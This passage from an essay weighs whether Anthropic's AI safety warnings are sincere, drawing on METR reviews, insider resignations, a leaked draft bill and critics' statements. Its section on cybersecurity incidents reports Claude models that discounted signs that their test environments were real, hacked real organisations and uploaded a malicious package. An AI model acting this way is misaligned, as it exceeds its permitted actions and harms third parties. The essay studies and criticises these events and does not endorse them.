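On that reading, the public's main protection is a limit on Claude's abilities that Anthropic is working to remove. The safety work may still be useful and may improve in time, but METR did not find that it was the reason the risk was low.

Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. It did redact METR's next assessment, in November. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the redactions covered a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster.

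METR was examining how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. The RSP depends on the same question, because Anthropic set its threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what the public and METR were told. The public version of the August report put the acceleration at "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic added that it might plausibly exceed 2, and METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. With estimates this close to 2, the conclusion depends largely on who makes them. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who serves as Responsible Scaling Officer,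 acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

Outside evaluators' access to Anthropic has improved since the summer. Amodei pledged in September to give them "employee-like access". The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) says that six METR staff began work on those terms in October, with company hardware and office space, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

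*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies (as METR acknowledges), and Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. The reviews published since then count against the suspicion that these ties would make METR lenient. Gyges is right about authority, though, because METR can warn the public about a model but can't delay its release.

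### When Claude reached real systems

Cybersecurity incidents involving Claude in 2026 seriously undermined the idea that Anthropic had its own testing under control. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four hacking tests in which Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had connected it to the internet, and it broke into the systems of real organisations. In one case Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but found no attempt to hide what they had done.

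The company disclosed three of these incidents on 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search had missed a batch. Staff discovered the omission in August because they were preparing transcripts for an outside inspection by METR. They found a fourth incident, dating from January, before METR had read anything. A much wider search, of about 481 million transcripts, found nothing else as serious.

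The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise, so a misconfiguration can't explain what happened there. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute reported this publicly on 4 August. As is normal in such tests, the model ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, so the incidents provide little evidence about how well those safeguards work. They provide more evidence about Claude's training, which is supposed to work even when the other safeguards are off.

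The company had accepted this by the end of August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company said it had described both tendencies in earlier documents about its models.

Anthropic gave Congress a milder account. In a letter, it called the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints against the company by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, which includes the letter. Anthropic later walked the statement back, and Amodei agreed that it could have handled the matter better. "Misaligned goals" may be a narrower phrase than "alignment issues",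 so the two accounts might be compatible, but a legislator who read only the letter would still have thought that the fault lay with the test and not with Claude. That was a bad impression to give Congress, since Anthropic says that only governments can impose the strictest safeguards on everyone.

The incidents also led to something close to the pause that critics had given up on. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Anthropic and OpenAI both took steps to pause training while they investigated, partly because employees pressured them. More than 1,300 people at the leading laboratories had signed a letter in July asking for ways to slow the automation of AI development. Nolan adds that both companies were reportedly working on more powerful models meanwhile. Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit publicly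 that he was wrong if Anthropic ever made an important sacrifice by pausing for an extended period, but nothing yet reported about this pause meets that standard.

### What insiders say

Coxon's resignation in September 2026 is more informative than Sharma's in February, because Coxon made a specific accusation. He wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the danger but are "locked in a race to get there first" on the theory that no rival would be as responsible. He had spent three years on research into training models, so he was well placed to see the race but less so to judge the safeguards.

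Two colleagues who stayed backed parts of his account. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Both men spoke while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which makes it hard to dismiss their remarks as marketing. Their remarks also suggest that the RSP's promise not to use contracts to stop employees from raising safety concerns has some effect.

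Amodei's defence accepts much of Coxon's description. In the reply to Calvin that Mowshowitz reprints, he argues that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry by showing that responsible development is possible, and that it can do this far better from the frontier. He also lists decisions that he says cost the company money, and defends the changes to the RSP as necessary for flexibility. He and Coxon agree that Anthropic competes because it trusts itself more than its rivals, but they disagree about whether that is a good enough reason. The argument is a problem for anyone who wants the company constrained, because it can justify staying in the race at almost any level of danger as long as someone else is worse.

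Some critics conclude that nobody should trust Anthropic unless its governance changes. They complained in late 2025 that outsiders couldn't tell whether directors appointed by the Trust could dismiss the chief executive, because an agreement with investors was unpublished. Others in the same community replied that this case was one-sided, since it treated changes of mind as signs of deceit and never set a standard for comparing Anthropic's conduct with that of other AI companies. The reply is persuasive about motives, which the known facts don't settle, but weaker about the board's power to hold the company to its promises. Even an honest chief executive can persuade himself to drop a burdensome promise, and a board exists partly to stop him. The Trust's powers under version 3.2 are a modest step toward such a check. They will mean more if the Trust uses them to request a review that the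 executives don't want.

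## Whether the warnings serve marketing or lobbying

Cooper said that critics call Anthropic's safety work good branding and good for business. They are partly right, since the company sells mostly to businesses that want reliable models, and one employee has admitted that the RSP helped it recruit. But many critics go further and say that Anthropic warns about AI only for profit or influence. They usually argue that the warnings are either advertising or a way to get favourable laws.

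### The marketing argument

The blogger Scott Alexander sums up the cynics' reasoning in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026): a machine clever enough to wipe out humanity must also be clever enough to do office work. In full, the argument goes like this:

1. A warning that a model is dangerous tells people that it is powerful, and the company giving the warning looks careful.
2. Businesses pay for powerful and reliable models, and investors pay for a share of the companies that make them.
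3. Anthropic's warnings therefore bring in money.
4. Anthropic therefore issues the warnings in order to bring in money.

The first two steps are plausible, but the third is less certain than it sounds. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, writes that the airline industry found that voicing a fear about your own product is worse than saying nothing. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker complained that Amodei's warnings had contributed to the American backlash against AI, especially against data centres, and urged him to be a more positive advocate for his industry.

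*Негативна реакція на ШІ є «фундаментально кризою довіри»* (Сизов, 2026) reports Amodei's reply that his writing was about evenly balanced between risks and benefits, and that warnings were not the main cause of the hostility. He blamed a crisis of trust, in which ordinary people suspect companies, governments and the technology industry of always finding new ways to cheat them. *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he thought the fairest criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not delivered. Amodei was judging his own writing, weeks before his company's expected share offering. Still, Baker's complaint counts against the view that the warnings are meant to please investors. Business customers may react differently, so the warnings could still be profitable overall.

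Even if the warnings serve marketing or lobbying, step 4 doesn't follow. A dentist earns money by warning patients about gum disease, and the patients still have good reason to listen. To show that money is the motive, a critic would need more evidence, such as an internal document or a pattern in which the warnings get stronger when they help sales and weaker when they don't.

Khlaaf's comment on the 2026 rewrite of the RSP shows how hard such an accusation can be to test. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she says that Anthropic was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself because it no longer served the company's interest. On this view, Anthropic was marketing itself both when it made the promises and when it withdrew them. She may be right both times, but if her theory can explain opposite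 actions, neither is much evidence for it.

A later exchange with Cooper counts against the marketing argument. In September 2026 Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complains in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) that Amodei changed the subject to Coxon's resignation, and came closest to answering when he said that the chance of things going wrong was not all that high. If Amodei used fear to sell Claude, he passed up a good opportunity. With a share offering two months away, he may have had a reason to sound less alarmed than he was.

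### The regulatory capture argument

The lobbying version has more steps:

1. Complying with rules costs money, and the same cost hurts a small company more than a rich one.
2. Anthropic is rich, so strict rules would hurt its smaller competitors more.
3. Frightened legislators pass strict rules.
4. Anthropic therefore gains by frightening them.
5. Anthropic therefore exaggerates the danger in order to get the rules.

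The earlier steps don't support two claims implicit in step 5: that the danger is smaller than Anthropic says, and that Anthropic issues the warnings because it gains from them.

In mid-November 2025, after Senator Chris Murphy reacted with alarm to the espionage report, LeCun told him he was "being played" and accused Anthropic of wanting to regulate open-source models out of existence. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had said in June 2025 that Amodei thought AI so scary that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei denied this, and Nvidia responded that summer by condemning lobbying for "regulatory capture against open source". After the broadcast, Reason complained that rich companies could afford the regulation Amodei wanted.

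LeCun and Nvidia had interests of their own. LeCun worked for Meta, which released open models, and now runs an AI company worth $3 billion, according to Alexander. Nvidia wanted to sell chips to China, while Amodei supported export controls on those chips. If benefiting from a claim were enough to discredit it, that would discredit their accusations as well as Anthropic's warnings.

The laws Anthropic has supported are a better test. Amodei lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. SB 53, in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, put their main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Start-ups below the threshold are exempt from most of these duties, so step 2 fails for these two laws. According to 中财网's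 *Anthropic CEO称AI backlash根源是信任危机* (2026), Amodei also said in August that Anthropic's proposals were meant to slow the large frontier companies and give smaller ones more room. The revenue thresholds are consistent with that.

This answers Reason better than it answers LeCun. Meta's revenue is far above $500 million, so a law that spares start-ups can still burden the company whose open models he was defending. Anthropic also had an advantage under SB 53, which required little new of it because it had been publishing a safety framework since 2023, but required more of less careful rivals. Still, the main burden is writing documents and reporting incidents. Neither law bans open models, and a company that wanted to eliminate them would have needed much harsher laws.

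### The leaked draft bill

Critics found stronger evidence of self-interest in a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices and Politico published on 16 October 2026. The bill, as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and inspect the laboratories, which could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

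The bill would also have overridden parts of state law. Four months earlier, Anthropic had asked Congress not to block state rules unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026).

Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft read like business interests "winning out over its purported safety concerns". He called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, and argued that it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Mowshowitz thought the draft was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, but not clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would remove.

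Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a statement that Mowshowitz reprints in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). He said the thresholds came directly from California law. California uses those figures to define the catastrophic risks that companies must plan for, but the draft used them to limit when the government could stop a release. A threshold that works for planning may be far too high for deciding when the government can block a release.

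Cimino also argued that a government could abuse the power to halt a model, so a court should apply a meaningful standard before allowing it. Mowshowitz takes that risk seriously, but replies that some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone, so the government should be able to halt a model first and argue afterwards. He points out that the government had already halted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in an ad hoc way. After that, Anthropic had an obvious commercial reason, as well as a principled one, to want a strict standard for halting models.

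The draft is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's proposal to regulate AI the way the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. An aircraft maker has to show that a new design is safe before it can carry passengers, whereas under Anthropic's draft the government would have had to show that disaster was imminent before it could stop a model.

All this suggests that Anthropic protects its own interests when it helps write the rules, but it does not fit LeCun's accusation well. A high bar for blocking models would have protected OpenAI and Meta as much as Anthropic, and so would a uniform federal law in place of state ones. A company trying to scare Congress into crushing its competitors would have asked for stricter rules.

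Within days, Anthropic promised to revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). In early December, Amodei conceded that the company should not have presented the text as what looked like a complete bill and that the provisions on overriding state law were too broad, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 (*一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车*, 2026).

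### Scott Alexander's defence

In October 2026 Alexander called the stories about corporate plots "clearly false" and gave three replies to them. He co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027* with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the former insiders he cites, so he is not a neutral judge.

Alexander first says that AI experts outside the big companies are just as worried as those inside. He cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. He also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three winners of the Turing Award for deep learning, who both began warning the public in 2023. He says neither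 was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton had worked at Google until he left to speak out.

These figures are good evidence that Anthropic did not invent the fear of catastrophe. They don't confirm its particular claims, such as the share of the espionage campaign that Claude carried out or the loss of half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Anthropic could also be overstating a risk that most experts take seriously.

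Alexander also argues that the leaders now giving warnings gave the same ones before they had companies. In October 2013, when he did not work in technology, Amodei took part in a debate about superintelligence and how to make it safe. In a 2017 podcast, as an OpenAI employee, he worried about an arms race between AI developers and hoped to make them cooperate. This history makes it very unlikely that he made up his concern to sell Claude. It is weaker evidence about how a large company uses that concern now, since its staff can choose which dangers to publicize, and when, for commercial reasons even if the chief executive is sincere.

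His last reply is that if the plots were real, they would be "incredibly dumb". Baker's complaint supports him, and so does the registration statement for Anthropic's share offering. According to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company told investors in that statement that its positions on AI safety and regulation could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Lawyers list every conceivable risk in such documents to protect the company from lawsuits, so the sentence alone proves little. But President Trump had already attacked Amodei on social media in September. However, companies do sometimes adopt dumb strategies, and one that annoys the White House may still appeal to customers and recruits.

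### What Anthropic gave up

Amodei prefers to answer the question of motive by pointing to sacrifices. At the Council on Foreign Relations in early 2025, the council's president, Mike Froman, told him that a cynic would say "this is all marketing" and asked for specific examples. CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* has the transcript. Amodei gave four:

- Anthropic had funded research into the inner workings of models for about four years before it had any commercial value, and had published all of it.
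- It had trained Claude on a set of written principles that it could show to Congress.
- It had delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months, just before ChatGPT appeared, because it was unsure of the model's safety and did not want to start a race.
- It had been the first company to adopt a responsible scaling policy, and its commitments had "held up pretty well".

The last example is weaker now because Anthropic dropped its promise to pause a year later. The written principles are also a way to make a better product. The delay is more persuasive because Anthropic may have lost the chance to launch the product that made AI famous, and so few people were watching that the delay would have been poor advertising. But the explanation for the delay comes from Amodei himself.

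Such sacrifices matter as costly signals, which are evidence of sincerity because an insincere company would not send them. The loss has to be measured net of any benefit, since a cynical company might well give up a lot of revenue for a reputation that it expected to bring the money back.

Amodei and Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI, argued over Anthropic's record in October 2026. Mowshowitz lists Calvin's nine criticisms. Four are about Anthropic's drive to build more powerful AI: an in-house chip team, deals for $500 billion in computing power, Claude "leading" 26% of AI development tasks, and heavy spending on speeding up AI research. Two are about weaker commitments: the rewritten RSP and a separate "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on models used only inside the company. The others are the misleading letter to Congress, the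 leaked bill, and the comment, made after the White House's AI accords, that "you can't do safety from second place".

Amodei answered that the first four were ordinary business and predated his call to slow frontier AI development. He stood by the two policy changes but accepted that Anthropic could have handled the last three better. He also listed nine of his own decisions from the past year. He said they had cost the company money and far outweighed Calvin's list.

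| Amodei's decisions | What outsiders can document | Other possible reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying the general release of Mythos-class models | Limited access from April, general release in June | Avoiding blame for cyberattacks |
| Strict biological safeguards | The safeguards exist; the lost sales rest on Amodei's word | An attack traced to Claude could ruin the company |
| The clash with the Pentagon | A court case over its "supply chain risk" label | Anthropic may not have expected so high a price |
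| Supporting chip export controls; refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control | Public positions | The controls hold back Chinese competitors |
| Supporting SB 53; publishing an essay calling for binding regulation | Political attacks on the company | Anthropic already did much of what SB 53 requires |
| Extensive reports on its models | Embarrassing disclosures | Credibility with customers and regulators |
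| Giving 5% in stock to a public benefit fund | The gift | Goodwill before the share offering |

According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei said that Anthropic had the Mythos models in February but kept them from general release until it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Meanwhile, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote. The public can confirm the restricted release in April and the general one in June, but the February date and the size of the lost lead come from Amodei's own account. The sacrifice was probably real, but withholding a model as too dangerous is also very good advertising for its power, and it doesn't stop the company from using the model in its own research.

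Amodei said that rivals sometimes use the strictness of Anthropic's biological safeguards to win customers from it. This claim is harder to accept in full, because Anthropic itself had called the cost of its May 2025 safeguards reasonable. Later safeguards may have cost more, but he gave no figure.

Chip export controls come closer to regulatory capture than SB 53 does. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei described DeepSeek as the first Chinese company able to match American developers' engineering, said this worried him, and called the controls "quite essential". He defends them on national security grounds, and they also handicap his competitors. The best-documented harm to Anthropic comes from its dispute with the Pentagon, because the government imposed that harm and Anthropic is still contesting it in court.

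Mowshowitz accepts that the nine decisions came at substantial cost and doesn't think any was a nefarious scheme, but he believes other legitimate considerations left Anthropic little choice in several cases. The decisions make it hard to believe that the safety work is only marketing. But Calvin's criticisms still stand, because a company that sincerely feared AI and was determined to build it first would make these decisions and also do the things Calvin criticizes.

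### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories say that Anthropic warns of AI that improves itself and escapes human control, "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of using safety branding to court investors, employees and the public while quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and call on people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

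The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart, three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics and a former prime minister of Nepal. Soares also signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Both could sign because the text attributes the warning to Anthropic without stating whether it is true, so Verdon can read it as an attack on hypocritical alarmism and Soares can read it as an attack on recklessness. Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, and Igor Babuschkin of River AI are among the signatories who run their own AI companies.

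Their charges vary in strength. Amodei's own strategy requires Anthropic to be at the frontier, so he can hardly deny that it is racing. The leaked bill gives some support to the charge of self-serving lobbying. It is unfair to call the biggest change to the RSP quiet, because Anthropic announced it in a public post and defended it in Time magazine.

The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) contrasts the company's public image with its attempt to build self-improving AI. According to Constantin's *'Not a safe AI company'* (2026), the center also says that Anthropic pitches self-improvement to investors as a core advantage while warning the public about it. This is the critics' best example of one claim serving as both a warning and a sales pitch, though it doesn't make the warning insincere. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, seems to agree, since he described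 the danger as a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". That is an accusation of self-deception, which a company can't rebut by making sacrifices to show that it is sincere.

Amodei addressed the lobbying charge in early December, when he replied on X to a critic of Anthropic's record on regulation. 凤凰网科技 reports that he rejected the criticism and promised that the company would support five measures: internal risk assessments, mandatory tests and audits, evaluators with employee-like access, waiting periods to slow AI's self-improvement, and powers to delay or block dangerous releases. He also said that federal law should mainly set a minimum for the states. He expects the next few months to be busy for AI legislation, so outsiders will soon be able to compare the bills Anthropic supports with his list.
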